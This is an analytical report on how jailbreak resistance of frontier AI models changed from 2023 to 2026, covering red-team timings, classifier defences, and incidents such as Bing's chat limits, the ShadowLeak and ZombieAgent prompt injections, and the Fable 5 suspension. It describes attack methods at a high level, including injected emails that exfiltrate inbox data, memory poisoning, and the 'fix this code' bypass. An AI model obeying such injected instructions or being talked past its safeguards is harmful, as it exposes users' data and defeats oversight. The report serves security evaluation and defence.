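Published jailbreaks sometimes work on newer models without any changes. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (*Security Stress Test*, 2026) tried a jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro that somebody had posted on social media for the older DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked in every test and took about 15 minutes of effort, although the model had refused every harmful request when asked plainly. According to Fortune (2025), researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, an earlier DeepSeek model, and all of them worked.

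#### The 0DIN count

Old jailbreak prompts work less often against the most heavily defended models. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, tests each new model with its catalogue of known jailbreaks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 at launch.

The count comes from 0DIN, a vendor that also markets a scanner for such tests. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so readers can't calculate a success rate, and doesn't say how dangerous an answer had to be for a jailbreak to qualify. The suspension of Fable 5 cut the model's test short, and Hall expected the count to rise.

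Such a catalogue may also exaggerate the improvement. People submit jailbreaks that work on the models of the time, so jailbreaks collected when older models were in use should work better on those models than on a new one. The fall from 130 to 11 could therefore be much larger than any fall in the number of undiscovered jailbreaks.

#### Independent tests

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides a check in which the number of attempts is known. Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that the answer was harmful. Some attacks used fixed disguises, including codes, split-up requests and DAN-style role-play. In the others, an AI model wrote new prompts.

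| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR, repeated rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Search through many branching rewrites | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed disguises succeeded only 17 times in 46,956 attempts on Fable 5. This supports 0DIN's finding that old jailbreaks rarely still work on that model, and that fewer work on it than on Opus 4.8. However, PAIR still worked in 2026, two years after it kept working through the GPT-3.5 update. The PAIR tests covered only some of the requests, so the two PAIR figures aren't directly comparable, but neither model was close to immune. A developer can apparently block old prompts almost completely while an old method of writing new ones still works.

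A technique can also start working again after a developer has nearly blocked it. Persuasion rarely worked on Fable 5, but it was about 18 times as successful on its successor, Fable 5.1. Some of that increase may come from the attacking model, because Franco used a newer one to write the prompts for Fable 5.1 and has not retested Fable 5 with it. Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44% of the prompts in the persuasion and branching-search tests, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Among answered prompts, the branching search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, so the unanswered prompts explain much of the difference in that test. They don't explain the difference in persuasion, which succeeded on 0.7% of answered prompts for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

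Franco did not model all the instructions, filters and monitoring that surround a model in production, so real attackers might succeed less often. The result still gives developers a reason to rerun old attacks on every new version, including point releases.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* sets a higher bar for attackers by requiring a jailbreak to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or hacking. The testers estimated that finding one for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with their tools would cost more than $14,000, if one existed. Developing one for Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested cost $58, and some of the successful attacks used parts from public forums and code collections.

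The Leaderboard's result is compatible with 0DIN's count of eleven, because a jailbreak that works on only a few requests could be in the catalogue without meeting the Leaderboard's definition. The Leaderboard also appeared four weeks after Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, so it may have tested a better defended product than 0DIN did. Whether an old technique returns seems to depend more on the developer than on the technique's age.

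### Biases in public reports

People post jailbreaks that work and seldom mention the days they spent on ones that didn't. A model that resists attack for three months doesn't make headlines for it. Cases such as Grok 4 and GPT-5 therefore don't show how long a first jailbreak typically takes. Many claims also come from companies that sell security testing, which gain publicity from breaking a famous model quickly. Franco's test and the Leaderboard are more informative in this respect because they report failures as well as successes.

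Public reports can overstate how vulnerable a model is to a typical attacker, but they can also understate how vulnerable it is to a careful one, because some techniques stay private. In Shen and colleagues' data, one group of jailbreaks took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had explicitly asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Anyone watching only Reddit would have dated these jailbreaks almost five months too late, and would have missed any jailbreak that never leaked.

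Changes in where people post can also look like changes in the number of jailbreaks. JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. Most of the new jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found had come from Reddit and Discord, but from September more than 75% came from websites.

Judging whether a jailbreak succeeded is also difficult. In Franco's test of PAIR on Opus 4.8, the five judges confirmed only 15.5% of the answers that a single automated scorer had flagged. A screenshot of an answer's first few lines can also miss a successful jailbreak. About a fifth of the confirmed answers in a sample from Fable 5.1 began by refusing or objecting, then supplied the harmful material.

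Most counts also give a rude answer the same weight as a dangerous one. Shen and colleagues' forbidden questions included legal opinions and political lobbying, and GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the lobbying questions without any jailbreak. Franco's requests ranged from insults and copyright infringement to malware and child exploitation. The two attacks that all three Anthropic models faced succeeded most often against Fable 5.1, at 8.19% overall, compared with 5.76% for Opus 4.8. But on cybersecurity requests they succeeded 1.17% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.24% against Opus 4.8, so a company worried about hackers would have been better off with Fable 5.1.

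## Repeated testing by expert teams

Before releasing a model, some developers invite outside experts to attack its safeguards. These teams record how long each attack takes and report failures as well as successes, so their results avoid much of the bias in public jailbreak claims. Some teams test successive models, or the same model before and after a patch. Changes in how long these teams need to find a jailbreak are the best available evidence on whether jailbreaks are becoming harder to find.

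### Results up to late 2025

By late 2025, AISI had spent about two years testing the safeguards of most leading developers. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks. They count an attack as a success only if it reliably extracts forbidden information, about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would give it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that they found such a jailbreak in every system they tested, but the expert time they needed varied enormously:

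| What AISI compared | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, on biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, on biology | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | 10 minutes (not biology) | 5 hours (biology) |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

In the first comparison, an attack that was already public worked on 98% of the harmful requests to the earlier model. The later model required a new and more complex attack, which worked on 89%. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. It also warns that a model may comply with a harmful request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice can't use.

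The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change from minutes to hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. Two searches on one subject are weak evidence for that figure, because luck strongly affects how long a search takes. If the two models had been equally hard to break and the testers had searched at random, there would have been about a 2% chance of the second search taking at least 42 times as long as the first. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true improvement could be much smaller or much larger than 40-fold.

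### Investment or capability

AISI thinks models have become more resistant to jailbreaks mainly because developers put money and effort into safeguards. It has seen little evidence that models resist jailbreaks once they are clever enough to recognise what an attacker is doing, as some researchers had hoped.

Some of AISI's evidence comes from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, a security company, in which people attacked many models. AISI compared each model's resistance to these attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.097), so capability, as measured by GPQA, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

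A more capable model can be easier to attack because it may be able to process a rare language or a code that the weaker model monitoring it cannot. An attacker can then hold a conversation that the monitor can't interpret. Ball and colleagues' proof about filters that use less compute than the model they protect describes an extreme version of this problem.

The difference between subjects is probably better evidence for AISI's view. A single model, with the same capability throughout, took five hours to break on biology and ten minutes on other requests. Developers had built extra monitoring only for biology. But biology may also be easier to defend. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a virus more dangerous, so a developer can block such questions without annoying many users.

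AISI's list of investments includes new training methods, new classifiers, and more work on finding and quickly patching universal jailbreaks. Past patches may therefore be one reason the later model took seven hours to break, but AISI doesn't separate their effect from that of the other investments.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies said that his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. The seven hours is therefore how long a team with the skills and tools of 2025 needed. If the team improves every year and its times stay the same, the safeguards must have improved too.

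### Constitutional Classifiers

One investment AISI mentions is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic writes a constitution, which is a list of what the model may and may not help with, and a language model turns it into many training examples. Anthropic uses these examples to train one classifier that checks the user's request and another that checks the answer as the model writes it. If a new kind of misuse appears, Anthropic can change the constitution and generate new examples.

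Anthropic first had 183 outsiders test a prototype by trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

Anthropic then built a lighter version. In a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack this version. The challenge had eight levels, and to pass each one, participants had to get the model to answer a forbidden question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic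 paid out $55,000.

In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. A check that uses little compute screens every exchange using the model's internal activity, and a stronger classifier examines the request and answer together only when an exchange is suspicious. Red teamers made 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious flaw, which was not a universal jailbreak.

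| Version | Hours of attack | Universal jailbreaks | Extra computing power | Effect on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Over 3,000 | None | Too much to deploy | Too many refusals |
| Lighter version, public challenge | About 3,700 | One | 23.7% | 0.38 percentage points more refused |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | About 1,700 | None | About 1% | 0.05% refused |

The successor clearly costs less to run and refuses fewer harmless requests, but it is less certain that it is also harder to break. If red teamers had found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as in the public challenge, they would still have had about a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours.

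Automated attacks may also break systems that have withstood thousands of hours of human attack. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, including Constitutional Classifiers. The only feedback it needs is whether the classifier blocked each attempt. However, its search triggers many blocks, so a developer that looks at patterns across many requests, instead of judging each one separately, could notice the attack and close the account before the search finishes.

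### GPT-5.5 and Fable 5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts on its own over many steps.

OpenAI responded with several changes to its safeguards. AISI couldn't verify whether they worked in the final version because the copy it received had a configuration problem. Other outside teams had also tested the model, and OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had found and confirmed. That retest covered only old attacks, so it doesn't show how long AISI would have needed to find a new one.

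Six hours is slightly less than AISI had needed for its hardest biology test, but this doesn't mean that OpenAI's safeguards had become worse. A developer can't block hacking requests as freely as dangerous biology requests, because security staff ask many of the same questions as criminals. Six hours is also far more than the ten minutes AISI had needed for non-biological requests to one model in 2025, although those requests may not have been about hacking.

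Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, did better. In the weeks before launch, AISI, the US government, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. AISI had broken every system it tested up to late 2025, but according to Anthropic, none of the testers found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually.

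Part of the explanation may be how much Fable 5 blocks. Many users complained that its safeguards were too broad. A classifier that blocks most requests resembling hacking leaves an attacker fewer ways to get past it.

Fable 5 also had narrow jailbreaks, one of which led to its suspension three days after launch. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), published the following week, reports the same pattern as Franco's test: fixed disguises hardly ever worked, and most successes came from programs that kept revising their prompts. A model can therefore withstand thousands of hours of search for a universal jailbreak and still answer some individual requests from a program that keeps revising them.

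### GPT-5.6

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI ran its largest automated search for jailbreaks up to then. The search took 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one chip running for 80 years. The search programs used several methods, including reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a reward when its attack works and gradually learns to produce better ones. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards against the best jailbreak the programs had found, which cut that jailbreak's success rate on long hacking tasks from 10% to zero.

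The fall to zero shows that a developer can close a flaw it has found and studied, but not which other attacks the repair stopped. AISI's tests of the same model suggest that many flaws remained. AISI attacked the model, reported its jailbreaks and waited for OpenAI to improve the system before attacking again. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

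By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI still expected more testing to turn up similar ones, which would mean the patches were narrow.

These rounds come close to the ideal test of patch breadth, because the same experts attacked before and after each repair. But OpenAI doesn't report how long AISI needed in each round, which would be the most informative figure. An increase from two hours in the first round to twenty in the last would mean the repairs made the model considerably harder to break, even though AISI always succeeded. If AISI needed three hours every time, the repairs achieved almost nothing against experts.

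AISI found in hours what OpenAI's programs had not led it to fix in 700,000 GPU-hours. People and programs probably search in different places. A program can try enormous numbers of variations on an idea, while an expert may think of something the program would never have tried. If so, fixing everything that one method finds may do little to hinder the other. The same would apply to human teams with different habits, which is a reason to use several. Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for over a month, and OpenAI mitigated everything they found before launch.

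#### FAR.AI's count

A few weeks later, the research organisation FAR.AI published the first results of its AI Security Leaderboard. Its automated toolkit found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four models it tested, and none in the other two, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most tests stop at the first success, so a developer that learns of one universal jailbreak may think it has one problem to fix when hundreds of others already work. But FAR.AI's toolkit builds its attacks by recombining a limited set of parts, so many of the jailbreaks counted probably share components. A patch that made one common component useless might stop dozens of them at once, so a developer could need far fewer patches than there are jailbreaks.

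The result for GPT-5.6 Sol and AISI's success in every round can both be right, because OpenAI had patched AISI's jailbreaks by the time it launched the model, and AISI had information about the safeguards that FAR.AI's toolkit lacked. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, a jailbreak that takes ten hours costs $2,000, compared with the $14,000 or more that FAR.AI estimated for its own tools. An automated search can therefore find nothing even when a skilled person could find an attack for less money.

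### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It was the first model OpenAI placed in its highest category of cybersecurity risk, because it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections.

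#### Old jailbreaks, variations and new ones

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test on the model with its safeguards running:

| Attack on GPT-6 Astra | Result |
|---|---|
| Hacking jailbreaks reported for earlier models | None led to a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a set of tasks based on real software flaws |
| Systematic variations on known jailbreaks | None led to a successful exploit |
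| Searches for new techniques | Found more jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, which OpenAI then mitigated |

The second row is encouraging because OpenAI's variations failed, whereas a slight variant of the old attack was enough to beat the retrained program in the KataGo experiments. OpenAI's protection evidently extended some way beyond the attacks the company already knew about. But OpenAI had changed both the model and its safeguards since the original reports, so it isn't clear how much of that protection came from the patches. A new model may also resist an old jailbreak simply because it responds differently to the same words.

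The third row shows that there were still jailbreaks to find. OpenAI's red team had an advantage in these searches because it could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. OpenAI estimates that one part of the automated search used 200,000 GPU-hours. This estimate leaves out the rest of the effort and all the computing power used by the attacking programs, so it can't be compared with the 700,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6.

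Four private organisations also tested Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour, and OpenAI then checked how much of its ability the model kept. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had first tested whether a jailbreak produced forbidden answers to several different requests. The teams' lack of success probably reflects real improvement, but some of the difference may come from the change in criteria.

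The section on jailbreak tests in Astra's system card includes no result from AISI, unlike the same section in the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 system cards. This is unfortunate because AISI had jailbroken both of those models, so a test by the same team would have been the fairest comparison.

#### What retraining achieved

OpenAI also tested the models with the classifiers switched off. It used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that other AI models had written to defeat its earlier models. The table shows the share of these prompts that each model refused.

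| Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Hacking | 57.0% | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

The older models' scores are low partly because the attackers designed the prompts to beat them, so the table exaggerates the improvement. The 0DIN catalogue has a similar bias.

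However, an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of training wrote half of the prompts in each row. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, so even if it refused every prompt from the familiar attacker, it must have refused at least 94.6% of those from the unfamiliar one. The same calculation gives at least 83% for hacking. Astra's defences therefore worked beyond the attacker used in training, which is a broader repair than KataGo's training on rings achieved. In a separate test, Astra answered 97.8% of harmless biology questions, compared with 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it hadn't learned to refuse all biology questions.

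These results support AISI's view that investment matters more than capability. GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5 but barely more robust. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the new family, did far better than either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits new safety training for Astra's robustness. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate.

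The prompts were still fixed, and none of their writers could adapt to Astra. Astra also did better than its predecessors in another test, where attackers could read its answers and change their approach over several messages. These attackers were quite unlike those in its training. This result is stronger evidence of broad protection than the results on fixed prompts, although OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks.

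The safeguards as a whole had also become stricter. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, tested both models with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Some of the added protection therefore came from a lower threshold for refusing requests.

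#### Prompt injection

OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to train its models against prompt injection and to test them. GPT-Red learns by repeatedly attacking a model that is also learning to defend itself. When GPT-Red hid instructions in outside material, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of the attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%. The share of attacks that succeeded fell about 18-fold from Sol to Astra.

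A test by Gray Swan found a smaller gain. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions in coding, computer use and other tasks, and estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The rate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold reduction. The two tests measure different things, so the gains aren't directly comparable. But a model should do best against the attacker it trained with, so Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide to what other attackers would achieve.

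#### Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in the same month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as one of two versions of the same model, with added safeguards that limit what it will do for the general public in biology and hacking. In Franco's automated tests, it resisted hacking requests much better than Opus 4.8 but did worse overall. That fits the pattern AISI found in 2025, in which developers protected the subjects that worried them most and other requests were easier to unlock.

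### What the hours mean

The following table collects the main results from expert teams.

| Model | Testers | Subject | Expert time | Universal jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier unnamed model, 2024–25 | AISI | Biology | 10 minutes | Yes, already public |
| Unnamed model six months later | AISI | Biology | Over 7 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 6 hours | Yes |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | AISI, US government, private teams and Anthropic | Hacking | Thousands of hours in total | None found |
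| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | Often hours | Yes, in every round |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Four private teams | Hacking and other subjects | Not given | None that met OpenAI's criteria |

The table suggests that the best safeguards have improved since 2024, but not steadily and not at every developer. GPT-5.6 came out a month after Fable 5 and was apparently much easier for experts to break. The teams didn't all have the same access or use the same definition of a universal jailbreak, so small differences between their results mean little. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which should make later results easier to compare.

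#### Advantages of the testers

Experts who test a model for its developer usually have help that an ordinary attacker doesn't. For GPT-5.6, AISI could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and the exact wording of the rules it applies. It also saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An attacker with an ordinary account sees only that the system refused, and may not know whether the model or a classifier was responsible.

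Testers can also fail as often as they like, whereas a real attacker who triggers hundreds of blocks may lose their account. Many testers have attacked the same developer's models for years and reuse techniques from earlier launches. A jailbreak that takes AISI six hours could therefore take an equally talented outsider days or weeks.

However, once somebody has found a jailbreak, using it requires none of this access. The testers' advantages speed up the search, but the flaws they find are still real.

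#### Advantages of the attackers

Attackers far outnumber testers and have no deadline. A test before launch lasts weeks, while the model may stay in use for a year or more. The attackers' combined hours can soon exceed what a developer could pay for. If 10,000 people each spend an hour on a new model on its first day, they put in more time than all the participants in Anthropic's public challenge did in a week.

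Even thousands of hours of testing without a success put only a limited lower bound on the average time needed to find a universal jailbreak. Suppose testers have the same small chance of success in every hour. If a universal jailbreak took 1,000 hours to find on average, a 3,000-hour search would fail about 5% of the time. A failed search of that length therefore makes an average much below 1,000 hours unlikely, but it is consistent with an average of either 2,000 hours or a million. The bound is weaker if the testers kept trying similar ideas, because the later hours then added little evidence.

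The race model shows what such averages would mean after release if an expert works seven hours a day, each jailbreak lasts two days before the developer patches it, and patches don't make the next jailbreak harder to find.

| Average search for a new jailbreak | Experts searching | New jailbreaks | Time with a working jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 42 a day | Practically always |
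| 7 hours | 1 | 1 a day | 86% |
| 1,000 hours | 1 | 1 every 143 days | 1.4% |
| 1,000 hours | 100 | 1 every 1.4 days | 75% |

The improvement from ten minutes to seven hours was large, but a single full-time expert who needed seven hours to find a jailbreak would still have a working one most of the time. If each search took 1,000 hours, that expert would almost never have one. A hundred such experts who shared their finds would still usually have one, unless the developer noticed the jailbreaks sooner or patched them broadly enough to lengthen the next search.

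## Three repairs made under pressure

The two-day flaw lifetime in the race model is an assumption. Developers seldom publish when they learned of a flaw and when its repair reached users, but enough dates are public to compare three incidents. Microsoft limited the length of Bing chats in 2023, OpenAI twice repaired a data-theft flaw in ChatGPT in 2025, and Anthropic withdrew and repaired Fable 5 in 2026. Each company could change its product for everybody at once, but the changes varied widely in how long they took and how much they disrupted use.

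### Bing's chat limits

Microsoft unveiled a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of testers. Some of their conversations soon went wrong. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* mentions examples ranging from gaslighting to accidental racism. Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session* notes that some media outlets described the chatbot's answers as potentially dangerous.

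Microsoft had already acknowledged that very long conversations could confuse the model. On 17 February, it announced in *The new Bing & Edge* a limit of five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. The limit took effect that day, so users had a fix at most ten days after the problem first appeared in public.

Microsoft could fix the problem quickly because it didn't need to know why the model went wrong. It ended all conversations before they became long enough to cause trouble, instead of retraining the model or building a classifier to recognise bad answers.

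Such a limit stops any failure that needs more than five turns, including failures nobody has seen yet, but it doesn't stop failures that happen sooner. The GPT-5 jailbreaks that NeuralTrust and Tenable reported in 2025 took three and four messages, so both would have fitted within Bing's limit.

The five-turn limit hurt people who wanted long conversations. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure understates the limit's effect, because many shorter conversations would also have been cut off. If Microsoft counted both sides' messages, 50 messages are 25 turns, or five times the limit.

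Many users asked for longer chats, and after five days Microsoft raised the limit to six turns per conversation and 60 per day. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) records later increases to 15 turns and then, by 25 March, to 20 turns per conversation and 200 per day. A blunt limit can be a reasonable first response if the developer loosens it after learning more.

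When Microsoft announced the first increase, it said that "a handful of cases" had led to the limits, and that its internal testing would not typically have found such long and intricate conversations. This fits the pattern of public jailbreaks, in which many users quickly find what fewer testers missed.

But the Bing case is weak evidence about attackers. Microsoft described a model that became confused in long conversations, which could happen to users who were not trying to break it. Nobody needed to get around the limit to keep doing harm. The case is better evidence of how fast a central change can reach users when the developer is willing to remove part of the product.

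### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that spends five to 30 minutes reading websites and documents, then writes a report. Users can also let it read their email. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes a prompt injection that exploited this access. One email with hidden instructions made the feature collect personal data from the victim's inbox and send it to a server that the attacker controlled. The victim only had to ask for research that covered the inbox, and didn't have to open the email. Because the data was sent from OpenAI's servers, security software at the victim's workplace couldn't detect the transfer.

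OpenAI repaired the flaw, and Radware then found a way around the repair. Radware's *ZombieAgent* gives the dates for this second flaw. Radware reported both flaws through Bugcrowd, a company that receives such reports for OpenAI.

| | ShadowLeak | ZombieAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Radware reported it | 18 June 2025 | 26 September 2025 |
| Bugcrowd passed it to OpenAI | 19 June | 30 September |
| OpenAI fixed it | Early August | 16 December |
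| Time from report to fix | About seven weeks | 81 days |
| Radware announced it publicly | 18 September | 8 January 2026 |

The exact dates come from Radware. In The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the first report, but the quoted comments contain no dates. The August fix has some independent support. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger also dates new protections against this kind of leak to around August 2025.

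Both periods include more than repair time. According to Radware, OpenAI made the first fix without telling Radware and marked the flaw as resolved only on 3 September. In the second case, Bugcrowd reproduced the attack within four days. Four weeks later, after Radware asked about progress, Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again, and the fix came seven weeks after that. An outsider can't tell how much of this time went to engineering and how much to waiting in a queue.

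#### How reliable the attack was

Radware reports that its final version of ShadowLeak worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces part of an email that matches the one Radware published, and reports that the attack worked 50% of the time with one particular user request. The two companies may have tested different versions of the email, since Radware had several and sent OpenAI a more reliable one a day after the first report.

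The difference barely reduces the danger, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people at almost no cost and would still succeed against half of those who made a suitable request. The attack was harder to find than to use. Radware's first attempts failed because the agent recognised the instructions as malicious, and the researchers had to overcome several more obstacles before they could extract the data reliably.

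#### Why the first fix was too narrow

ShadowLeak extracted private data by adding it to a web address. When a browser opens an address, the website's owner can read everything in it. OpenAI's first fix stopped ChatGPT from altering the addresses it was given, but Radware then found a way to get data out without altering any of them.

ZombieAgent also went further than ShadowLeak. Radware showed that an attacker could plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, so that data kept leaking in later conversations, and could spread the attack to the victim's contacts. OpenAI had tried to keep the memory separate from connected accounts such as email, but the separation was incomplete.

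Rehberger had already described the idea behind the new leak in 2023. That year he also reported the general problem to OpenAI, which had no reward programme at the time and, as he recalls, little interest in fixing it. He reported it to Microsoft as well, because Bing's chatbot had the same flaw, and Microsoft blocked image loading in general that May. OpenAI added its first protection in December 2023. Rehberger later found ways past it, and also found that OpenAI's Mac and iPhone apps lacked it.

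Given this long history, the flaw's lifetime should be counted from the first report on 18 June to the second fix on 16 December, a span of 181 days. Radware had a working attack for at least about 130 of those days. Between the August fix and the September report, an attacker who had read Rehberger's work might have found the same route. By that count, OpenAI closed one route in seven weeks but left users exposed for about six months.

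#### A broader rule

In January 2026, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* explained a more general protection, under which ChatGPT automatically opens an address only if an independent index of the public web already contains it. The program that builds the index has no access to users' conversations, so the index is very unlikely to contain an address with someone's private data in it. If an address isn't in the index, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user.

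The rule doesn't require ChatGPT to recognise an attack. This matters because OpenAI has found that filters usually miss well-developed prompt injections, which read like ordinary business emails. OpenAI compares the problem to fraud against customer service staff, where a company can't train its employees never to believe a liar but can limit how much each of them may refund.

OpenAI rejected the simpler option of a list of trusted websites. Some trusted sites forward visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people might learn to click through them. The index also produces warnings for legitimate pages it doesn't contain, though OpenAI doesn't say how often.

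Rehberger calls the new protection a significant improvement but not a complete one. Small amounts of information can still leak, and a harder version of the 2023 idea remains possible, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI's developers also have to remember to apply the protection to each new feature, which they failed to do with the earlier protection. OpenAI describes the work as "not a one-time fix".

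There is no public evidence that criminals used ShadowLeak. Radware told The Record that it had seen no such attacks, but they leave no trace on the victim's network, so it would have had little chance of seeing them. When it announced ZombieAgent, Radware (2026) said that attackers were already exploiting the blind spot around AI agents, but it described no case. Radware sells products to protect companies from such attacks, so it has an interest in making the danger sound urgent.

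### The suspension of Fable 5

Within three days of Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026, Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have jailbroken it, and researchers at Amazon made a private report about it.

Anthropic replied that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. The company told SecurityWeek that a wider review of recent use had found no sign of anyone obtaining truly dangerous material.

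Others used a different standard. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. The brief post doesn't discuss how useful the answers would have been to an attacker, which was Anthropic's main point. But Anthropic was judging its own product from records that outsiders couldn't inspect.

#### From Amazon's report to the order

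The Amazon researchers gave Fable 5 some code with publicly known flaws and some with new ones they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so the researchers obtained much of what the safeguards were meant to withhold. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

It is unclear when Anthropic first learned of this. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, could not establish when Amazon contacted the company or why Amazon had tested the safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos models because of the danger to the financial system. According to Fortune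 (2026), Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

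The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had taken the report seriously. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company initially held that this was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter. If the first account is right, the government may have been reacting to the company's attitude as well as to the flaw.

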